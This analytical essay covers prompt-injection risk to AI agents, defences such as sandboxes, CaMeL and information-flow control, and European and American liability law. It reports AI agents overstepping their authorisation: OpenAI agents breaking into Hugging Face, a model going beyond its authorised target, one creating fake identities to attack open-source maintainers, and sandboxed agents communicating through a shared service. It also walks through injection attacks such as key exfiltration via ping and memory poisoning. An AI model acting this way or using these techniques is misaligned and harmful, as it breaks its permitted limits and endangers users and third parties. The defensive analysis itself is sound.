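An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For *p* = 0.0005 and *n* = 1,000, this gives about 0.39. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-5.6's rate against direct injections, the best model's rate in the 2025 competition, and 4 percent, the upper limit OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios.

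| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Real tries are not independent, as Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If tries were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 38 percent after ten tries and 99 percent after a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6 and 63 percent.

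This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 9.4 percent of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 4.7 percent, but after a hundred tries on each task, the attacker has broken almost all of the vulnerable half, or about 50 percent of the total. The formula overstates the risk to the well-protected tasks and understates it for the rest.

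Attackers succeed more often when they can reuse what worked before. In one test by Kurakin and colleagues, the attackers started without any known strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted them in 35 percent of scenarios when they couldn't keep a record of what had worked, but in only 5 percent when they could add each success to a shared list and use it in later scenarios. Similarly, a criminal who has broken one company's agent is better prepared to attack the next company's.

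An attack that has worked once will often work again. Suppose someone sends an injection to a million people who use the same agent. At 0.05 percent, the average success rate over all the attacks GPT-Red tried, we might expect about 500 successes. But if the attacker has first tested the text on a private copy of the agent, that average doesn't apply, and the success rate might be closer to that of the attacker's best text.

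Monitoring matters because failed attempts give defenders a chance to react. David C advises developers to log what an agent reads and does, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and failed requests to the agent's tools could reveal this early. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in attacks of up to 500 rounds, where a period of probing came before the breakthrough. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed.

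If a company blocked every attacker after 20 failures, someone with a 0.05 percent chance per try would succeed before being blocked only about 1 percent of the time. At 4 percent per try, that rises to 56 percent. Monitoring is therefore far more useful once the model is fairly resistant. It also has to be automatic, because the competition showed that a hijacked agent can give its user a normal answer.

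An attacker can avoid notice by practising elsewhere. GPT-Red perfected its vending machine attack in a simulation, and anyone can run a downloadable model such as Kimi K3 on private computers. Monitoring would then record only the finished attack.

### Patching a program and retraining a model

A programmer who fixes a buffer overflow with a correct length check can be sure that no input will overflow that buffer again. A patch may be incomplete, as Microsoft's first SharePoint patches were in 2025, but a reviewer can read the changed lines to see what they do, and the rest of the program stays the same.

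AI companies have begun to use retraining in much the same way. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attack on the company's browser agent that an earlier automated attacker had found. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a malicious email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and delivered it to all Atlas users.

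An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, though it can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. Microsoft couldn't do this in 2001, when most server owners hadn't installed the patch that would have stopped Code Red. Retraining may also protect against attacks that nobody has found yet, as GPT-5.6's results on unfamiliar tasks suggest, whereas a length check protects only one buffer.

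But retraining only makes a failure less likely. It adjusts many of the billions of numbers that a model's behaviour depends on, and no engineer can read those changes and confirm that no wording of the resignation email will work. OpenAI acknowledges that deterministic guarantees are "challenging" and that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The adjustment can also undo earlier progress. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic disclosed that one of its newer models did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in a test of attacks on coding agents. The usual precaution is regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after every change. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing. In ordinary software, a passed test means that the program will handle the same input correctly every time. But a model's replies involve chance, and small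 changes in wording can matter, so a model that passes a test may still fail when the same attack is repeated or reworded.

Many products share a few models, so a weakness in one model becomes a weakness in every agent built on it. Geer and colleagues raised a similar concern about Windows in 2003. As with Windows, the concentration also has an advantage, since retraining one model improves all the products that use it. Using a different model offers only limited protection. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that 15 to 50 percent of successful attacks also worked on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked across several companies' models and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. GPT-Red's attacks didn't always carry over from one model to another, because it had learned to look for each model's particular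 weaknesses.

### When there is no attacker

A model that ignored every injected instruction could still do harm, because agents sometimes go beyond the task their user gave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now lists protection against "unauthorized actions" separately from protection against people who misuse its models for cyberattacks.

OpenAI has made some progress through training. In its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to attack 48 percent of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. But Socket notes that OpenAI's documentation also describes simulations by outside evaluators in which Astra created fake identities and tried to attack the volunteers who maintain open-source software,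 to reach the programs that depend on their code. The improvement in OpenAI's tests evidently didn't carry over to situations those tests had left out, and OpenAI faces the same difficulty with prompt injection.

The comparison with databases doesn't help when an agent chooses a harmful way to carry out a legitimate user's command. A parameterised query only keeps a stranger's text from becoming a command, and a filter that searches incoming text for attacks would find nothing. Programmers who worked on SQL injection didn't have to consider this problem, because a database doesn't decide to delete a table as a step towards answering a question. A limit on which computers an agent can reach applies whether the agent is following a stranger's instructions or has misjudged its own task.

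## Can the system around the model make an agent safe?

Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious email, but the code around the model can block what the model then requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from this point and argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as operating systems treat programs, and enforce the rules outside it. A model that resists injection still helps, but security must not depend on it alone.

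### Eleven attacks on real products

The paper applies this view to 11 attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agent Devin. One attack used a code file with a hidden instruction for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked its user before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. The hidden instruction was to read secret keys and ping a domain name that contained them. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

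The paper sorts the attacks by which established security principles they violated. Each attack violated at least two:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data doesn't reach places where it doesn't belong, and untrusted data doesn't reach trusted ones | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task requires | 6 |
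| Complete mediation | A separate monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker can't change the settings and stored data that security relies on | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | Security survives a user who approves the wrong thing | 2 |

The counts are rough, because the researchers list more violations for some attacks in the paper's text than in its table. They also don't count how many attacks the principles would have stopped. According to the abstract, the principles "could have prevented these attacks", but according to the main text, they could only have mitigated many of them. The researchers analyzed the attacks in hindsight and didn't rebuild the products and repeat the attacks. They also admit that some of their suggested remedies are incomplete. For example, Copilot could refuse to create links to unsafe addresses, but nobody can list all the safe ones.

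The paper describes three problems as unsolved. Nobody can yet build a model that provably keeps instructions apart from data, turn an everyday request into exact security rules guaranteed to match it, or trace one piece of information through a model that has mixed it with others. The designs below try to work around the first problem, but they run into the other two.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

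Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app, because the right permissions change with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the page but not write on it.

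A rule must also check something that shows what the agent's action would do. A browser agent acts by clicking, and a click at the same spot could post a comment or delete a project, depending on what is on the screen. A system called ceLLMate therefore checks the messages the browser sends to the website, which show the click's effect, though it needs information from the website's developers to interpret them.

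A sandbox is simpler because it sets the same limits for every task, and OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the test worm completely. But other protections in such agents are often weak. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one whose makers had put security first, and found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents controlled file access at the same privilege level they used to process input, so the check was no better protected than the code it was supposed to restrain. The researchers concluded that well-known operating-system techniques would fix many of the flaws. They also found that running these agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration, which ordinary users can't be expected to supply.

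A sandbox can also have a way out that its designers overlooked. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had restricted their direct internet access but let them download software packages through a shared service. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, that service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. Agents in separate sandboxes also used it to communicate with one another.

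### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent if the agent can access private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025). Completely removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent that summarizes public web pages can have internet access if it has no private data, and an agent that searches private files can read a stranger's document if it can't send anything out.

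Designers can easily miss a route by which data can leave the system. In one of the 11 attacks, an attacker used a document or website to plant instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Disabling email alone would not have stopped this.

The rule is hard to apply to the most useful agents, because a mail assistant that can reply to messages has all three properties by design. It also doesn't prevent other harm, such as deleted files. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praised a set of designs by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that openly trade some usefulness for safety by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

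### Separating the planner from the reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a way to keep more of an agent's abilities. One model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A second model, which can't use tools, reads that text. Ordinary code stores the second model's answers under names such as "email-summary-1", and the first model refers to them by name without receiving the contents.

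Google DeepMind developed this idea into CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the system with an example request from the paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

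The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools. It writes a program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("latest")
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to forward all the user's mail. The instruction has no effect, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the notes and the program has no such step. The model that reads the notes might try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools to carry it out.

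The attacker can do better by replacing Bob's address with another one. The program then runs exactly as planned and sends the document to the attacker. Willison's 2023 design had this gap, and CaMeL closes it by tracking where each value came from. This is called information-flow control. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches labels to every value and passes them on to whatever the program derives from it:

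| Value | Derived from | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that others can edit | Untrusted source |
| `name` | `notes` | Untrusted source |
| `address` | `notes` | Untrusted source |
| `document` | The user's files, selected by `name` | Private, with a list of people who may read it, and chosen using untrusted text |

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, and this check doesn't depend on how persuasive the text in the notes is. The policy might allow the email only if the user already trusts the address or its owner is allowed to read the document. The attacker's address fails both tests, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user. If the attacker instead replaces the document's name with that of a salary list, the policy can check whether Bob is allowed to read that list.

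But a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so if Bob is a new contact with no access to the document, CaMeL will block the legitimate email too.

### How much usefulness is lost?

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Later tests give a much wider range. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands out work to several specialized ones. They ran each agent with CaMeL's split between planner and reader but without any policies on data:

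| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (excluding tasks it refused) | 91% | 84% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 48% |

Stronger models lose less of their score under CaMeL, presumably because they write programs that better anticipate what the tools will return. But Fable 5's result covers only 45 tasks. It refused the other 52, perhaps because it detected a prompt injection test. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL cut Fable 5's score from 88 to 67 percent and GPT-5.5's only from 88 to 82 percent.

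The policies that protected Bob's document reduce task completion more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. In *SPA* (2026), a related design, tracking the data reduced task completion from 53 to 29 percent. It prevented four successful attacks in 949 attempts, because planning in advance had already stopped the rest. This result may understate the value of data tracking, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts that mostly try to make the agent do something extra. An attacker who knew about the planner would concentrate on the data.

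In other tests, CaMeL was also both very secure and very restrictive. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. CaMeL had to be adapted to that test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

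Another defence in their study, Progent, reduced task completion less, by at most 7 percentage points. It limits which tools the agent may use for a given request and can update those limits during the task. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the adaptive attacks succeeded 52 percent of the time with no defence and 8 percent with Progent. At that rate, an attacker who can try repeatedly will still get through, but the improvement is large for such a small loss in task completion. ROPE, which checks whether sensitive values come from the user, caused a similarly small loss, though Ma also helped design it.

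Agents that operate a computer through its screen normally look at the screen before each step, which CaMeL's planner can't do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average program needed about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. That is better than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen, but a loss of at least 43 percent is a lot for a user to accept.

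### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL protects only the information flows it tracks. Garby and colleagues describe a leak through a step that the program skips. In a simplified version, a program marks every customer as rich, then removes the mark if the customer's secret account balance is low. CaMeL labels the mark as secret only if the removal step runs, so when the balance is high, the mark keeps its public label. If the program then sends an email only for customers marked as rich, the email reveals that the balance is high.

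Information can also lose its label when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on every agent in a system and asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL kept the database text away from the coordinating agent's planner, but the coordinating agent then included that text in its message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a command from its user. That agent emailed the data as well as sending the summary. When the researchers changed the system to send instructions and data separately, none of the benchmark's attacks worked.

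These gaps are errors in ordinary code, so programmers can fix them permanently, which they can't do with errors in a trained model. Garby and colleagues went further and designed a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that labels follow the data even through skipped steps. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL run without its policies and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

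### Who writes the policies?

Even the strongest tracking is useless without a policy that reflects what the user wants. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain these policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system, so it seems unrealistic to expect ordinary users to write their own policies.

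Agent developers could supply policies for common actions, such as sending email only to known contacts. But many things people want are hard to state exactly. For "Don't share sensitive data", what counts as sensitive depends on the recipient and the occasion. A language model could translate the user's wishes into formal rules, but the interpreter would then enforce any mistakes the model made in the translation.

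*Trident* (2026) explains why it also matters when the policy is written. Suppose a user asks an agent to handle an emailed request that specifies a payee and an amount. A policy written before the email is read will be too broad or too narrow, because its author doesn't know the payee or the amount. If a component writes the policy after reading the email, the sender can influence the policy.

### When outside text has to decide the next step

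Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. A user can give every detail ("Change my address to 1234 Maple Street"), name an action but leave its details to a document ("Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt"), or leave even the action open ("Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list"). Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 88 percent of the time when the user left the action open and 43 to 64 percent of the time when the user named it.

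Progent, ROPE and another system-level design called DRIFT kept the attack success rate at or below 11 percent for all these tasks. On many of the open ones, however, Progent and DRIFT did so by allowing the agent only to read, which also prevented it from doing what the user had asked. CaMeL has a similar problem with a to-do list, since its planner would have to foresee every task that might be on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Some tasks needed a further step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result.

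Letting the planner read the data and then plan again doesn't solve this. Once untrusted text has influenced a decision, a strict system has to label every later decision as untrusted too. *Trident* calls this "label creep". After a few steps everything carries the most restrictive label, and the agent can no longer do anything important.

### Wrong content that breaks no rule

A policy can't prevent harm that looks just like the task. If a supplier raises the amount on a bill, the agent will pay too much to a payee the user trusts. If someone edits a report to hide a fall in sales, the agent's summary will be wrong even though no data has gone anywhere it shouldn't. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that false data still misled CaMeL in 23 percent of tests with its normal policies. The strictest tracking stopped all of these attacks, but complete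 policies are much harder to define outside a test.

Errors of this kind don't require an attacker. In the industrial benchmark, agents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for other machines or dates. CaMeL's program, written before the data arrived, kept running as if the data were correct.

An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step to close cookie notices, so the reading model looked for one and returned the position of the fake. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website without departing from its plan. A rule against clicking would stop the agent from working, and whether a particular click is harmless depends on the reading model having read the screen correctly.

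### Approval prompts

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, most designs ask the user. CaMeL's developers name "user fatigue" as a known difficulty with this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request a year comes from an attack. Over 250 working days, a user who approves all 10,000 requests without reading them will be right 9,999 times.

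Experts make this sort of mistake too. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Other people choose weaker settings to avoid the prompts, as one OpenClaw owner did. One of the 11 attacks targeted the code editor Cursor and worked only if the developer had disabled confirmation for the tool involved or turned on a mode that runs most commands without approval.

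Approval prompts are more useful if they are rare, because a user who sees two a week may read them. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that tracks which files and network data each command uses. The shell runs a command without asking if data goes only where the rules allow, and requests approval otherwise. A prompt also has to give the user enough information to decide. For example, "Send this document to bob@example.com?" is a reasonable question only if the user knows Bob's address, which they probably don't if they asked the agent to look it up.

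### Exploit mitigation or memory-safe language?

A sandbox, like an exploit mitigation, limits what an attacker can do with a flaw but doesn't remove it. The model may still follow instructions in a stranger's text. The same is true of limits on tools and outgoing connections. Like the stack check in Windows Server 2003, these measures can protect users from flaws that nobody has found, but they leave other routes of attack open.

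CaMeL's split between planner and reader is closer to a memory-safe language. Nothing in the meeting notes can add a step to the program, just as no input can make safe Rust code write outside a buffer. Both guarantees come from the system's design, so they don't depend on recognising attacks. Garby and colleagues' language also has a counterpart to Rust's `unsafe` blocks, an explicit command for treating untrusted data as trusted, which reviewers can search for.

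The fake cookie notice shows the limits of the comparison. It resembles return-oriented programming, in which attackers reuse code already in the program. Rust also prevents the memory errors that such attacks start from, but CaMeL leaves the reading model as easy to fool as before. In that respect CaMeL is still a mitigation, though a very strong one.

The designs differ most from Rust in how much useful work they block. If Rust's compiler rejects a program, the programmer can usually rewrite it to do the same thing safely, and Google's developers seem to have worked no slower after switching to Rust. If CaMeL can't plan a task in advance, the user may have no safe way to get it done. In that respect, the designs are more like Windows XP Service Pack 2, which broke existing programs.

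### Could the safe settings become the default?

Optimists can point to how quickly the field has moved. When CaMeL appeared, Willison called it the first credible defence against prompt injection that didn't just add more AI. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that it seemed like "an important advance". By late 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed a family of such designs, including some that look for another way to finish a task when a rule blocks the first.

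The optimists also have a good argument that rules are easier to maintain than a model's trained behaviour. Engineers can read a rule, check it against a specification, and tighten it without accidentally allowing something it used to forbid. Retraining a model offers none of these assurances. If the trend in Peters-Gill and colleagues' results continues, better models will make the restrictions less of a burden without any change to the defence.

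Sceptics reply that better models will also be better at escaping. Some cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that a capable agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that OpenAI's sandbox violated least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow, so the incident doesn't count against systems that follow these principles. The diagnosis is fair, but one could say the same after almost any escape. The argument would be more convincing if a sandbox built on these principles had held against equally capable agents for a long time.

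The sceptics' stronger point is about the policies. Better models can write better plans, but they can't remove the ambiguity in what a user wants or make it safe to follow instructions in a stranger's email. The experiments so far support this. GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points when CaMeL only separated planning from reading, which many users might tolerate. But in the banking tests, CaMeL's data policies halved the number of tasks completed, which few people would accept.

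The loss is therefore most likely to become acceptable for tasks where the user names the action and the possible recipients are known, such as filing expenses or replying to colleagues. An agent could ship with a sandbox, tool limits and a list of trusted contacts and lose little on these tasks. A user who wants an agent to handle whatever arrives in the inbox would have to loosen those settings and then rely mainly on the model's own resistance.

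## Will courts, regulators and insurers make agent makers pay?

Safety settings make an agent less useful, so a company that doesn't pay for the harm its hijacked agents cause has a reason to leave those settings off. American software makers mostly avoided paying for such harm in the 2000s, because licences ruled out contract claims and negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. The EU has since removed part of that protection for software sold in Europe. The United States has no comparable national law, but California is suing OpenAI under general laws that long predate AI agents.

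### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if they weren't careless (European Parliament and Council, *on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC*, 2024). The victim still has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage. Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The preamble names AI systems as an example and treats their providers as manufacturers. Manufacturers can't use a licence to exclude this liability.

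Several of the rules fit cases of hijacked agents well. A security vulnerability can make a product defective, and the maker's liability isn't reduced because a criminal exploited it, whereas in American cases the criminal's involvement often ended the claim. A maker that controls its product's updates remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale, including those caused by machine learning or a missing security update. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect was likely, not explain how the AI system works.

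However, the directive lets only people, not companies, claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use for work. Stolen money and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves, although many hijackers seek them. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business. Volunteers who release an agent this way would therefore probably owe nothing, but a company that built their code into a commercial product could be liable for its defects.

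The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. That date still stood on 4 December, when *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet sent its implementing bill to parliament. Consumers can't rely on a directive against a company until their country has turned it into national law, so Austrians may have to wait. Agents already on sale stay under the old rules until an update or continued learning changes them substantially. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a substantial change.

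A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made other kinds of claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, argued for a new attempt in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the parties that normally support the Commission's president disagree about a new attempt.

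### A legal duty to ship safe defaults

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies before anyone has been harmed. Manufacturers must ship products in a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, or face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. These duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The duty to report attacks began on schedule on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

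Whether an agent falls under the act depends largely on where it runs. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, software that customers only use remotely is normally outside its scope. If they install a program that relies on the manufacturer's own remote computers, those computers count as part of the product. It is less clear what happens when the program uses a model rented from another company. The two laws would treat typical agents roughly as follows:

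| Kind of agent | Liability directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Paid program that the customer installs | Covered | Covered |
| Paid agent that runs entirely on the maker's computers | Covered | Usually not covered |
| Free agent from volunteers | Not covered | Not covered, or light duties |
| Paid program that contains the volunteers' agent | Covered | Covered |

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is unlikely to be applied literally, because the act ties this duty to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A literal reading would keep every agent that reads outside text off the market, since all of them are open to prompt injection. Orrick explains that some risk may remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it sufficiently, but the manufacturer can't base the threshold on its own costs or commercial strategy. If the available measures aren't enough, it may have to change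 the product's functions or intended purpose, for example by preventing a mail agent from writing to strangers.

Orrick's summary contains nothing specific to agents, and the Commission has left the overlap with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for possible later guidance. Even the reporting duty is hard to apply to agents. If a criminal finds a new wording that hijacks an agent, it is debatable whether this is a new vulnerability or another use of an old one.

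The AI Act has its own security requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, but a personal mail agent would rarely qualify. Lawmakers have postponed these requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act could nevertheless help victims in court. Under the liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement. From late 2027, a maker that shipped an installed agent with unsafe defaults might therefore face a fine and find it harder to defend itself if customers sue.

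### What the United States did instead

In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration asked Congress to stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract. It also proposed legal protection (a "safe harbor") for companies that follow good development practices. Congress did not pass such a law, and the Trump administration has focused more on reducing the burden of regulation.

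Some states have passed laws on AI. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was to blame, and the law creates no new right to compensation. Another California law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. It focuses on catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, rather than on much smaller harms like an emptied bank account. New York has passed a similar law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so their future is uncertain.

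### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta's office says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details. The office also accuses OpenAI of telling the public it had strong safeguards while deliberately removing them during experiments. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

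OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. But in 2020, a California judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants and fined the company $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million. The size of any penalty for OpenAI therefore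 depends heavily on whether a court counts incidents or misleading statements.

The nuisance claim is unusual but could succeed. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in arguably fits the traditional idea of nuisance better than lead paint does, because the harm came directly from OpenAI's own activity, like smoke from a factory. A state that sues in the public interest also avoids most of the obstacles that defeated software customers' lawsuits, such as licence terms.

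The case won't settle who pays for prompt injection, because no outsider had hijacked OpenAI's agents when they attacked others during a test. If an outsider hijacks an agent, its maker could again argue that an unforeseeable crime caused the loss. The claim about misleading assurances would apply more easily to prompt injection. A company could face it if it advertised its agent as safe with email while its own tests showed frequent hijackings.

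### Who would pay for a hijacked agent?

In an invented case, Clara, a private client of an accounting firm, asks the firm's bookkeeping agent to pay the bills in her inbox. A developer sold the agent to the firm, a second company supplies its model, and a third provides the connector that makes bank transfers. One bill is fake and contains a hidden instruction. The agent sends €8,000 to a criminal, forwards Clara's medical letters and deletes a folder of family photos. A specialist charges €1,500 to recover the photos.

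| Party | Reason to make it pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its model obeyed the criminal | Clara must show that the model was less safe than people may expect |
| Agent developer | It let the agent pay strangers without asking | American licences usually exclude such claims |
| Connector provider | It carried out the transfer | It did what the agent requested, as designed |
| Accounting firm | It chose the agent and offered it to clients | It is liable without fault in Europe mainly if it put its own brand on the agent |
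| Clara | She gave the agent access to her account | She probably had no way to judge the risk |

Under the EU directive, Clara could claim the €1,500 from the developer, and also from the model maker if the model itself was defective. Each would owe her the full sum, and they could argue afterwards about how to divide it. The directive wouldn't cover the €8,000, so she would recover only 16 percent of her financial loss. She would have to rely on data protection law for the leaked letters. She would recover nothing under the directive if she had also used the photos for her business.

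She might recover the €8,000 from the accounting firm under their contract, or from her bank if the law treats the transfer as unauthorised. European payment rules generally make banks refund unauthorised transfers, but it is unsettled whether a payment by the customer's own hijacked agent counts as one. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). This reverses Anderson's cash machine example, in which American banks had to prove the customer wrong. Federal rules still limit customers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but they exclude transfers by people the customer gave access to, and regulators didn't write them with agents in mind.

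### What counts as a defective agent?

Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers often call this the "state of the art" defence, but it depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not whether it could have been fixed. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, so the lack of a complete fix would not help the model maker here. The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the particular wording that fooled its model, but that argument is weak because the general vulnerability was already known.

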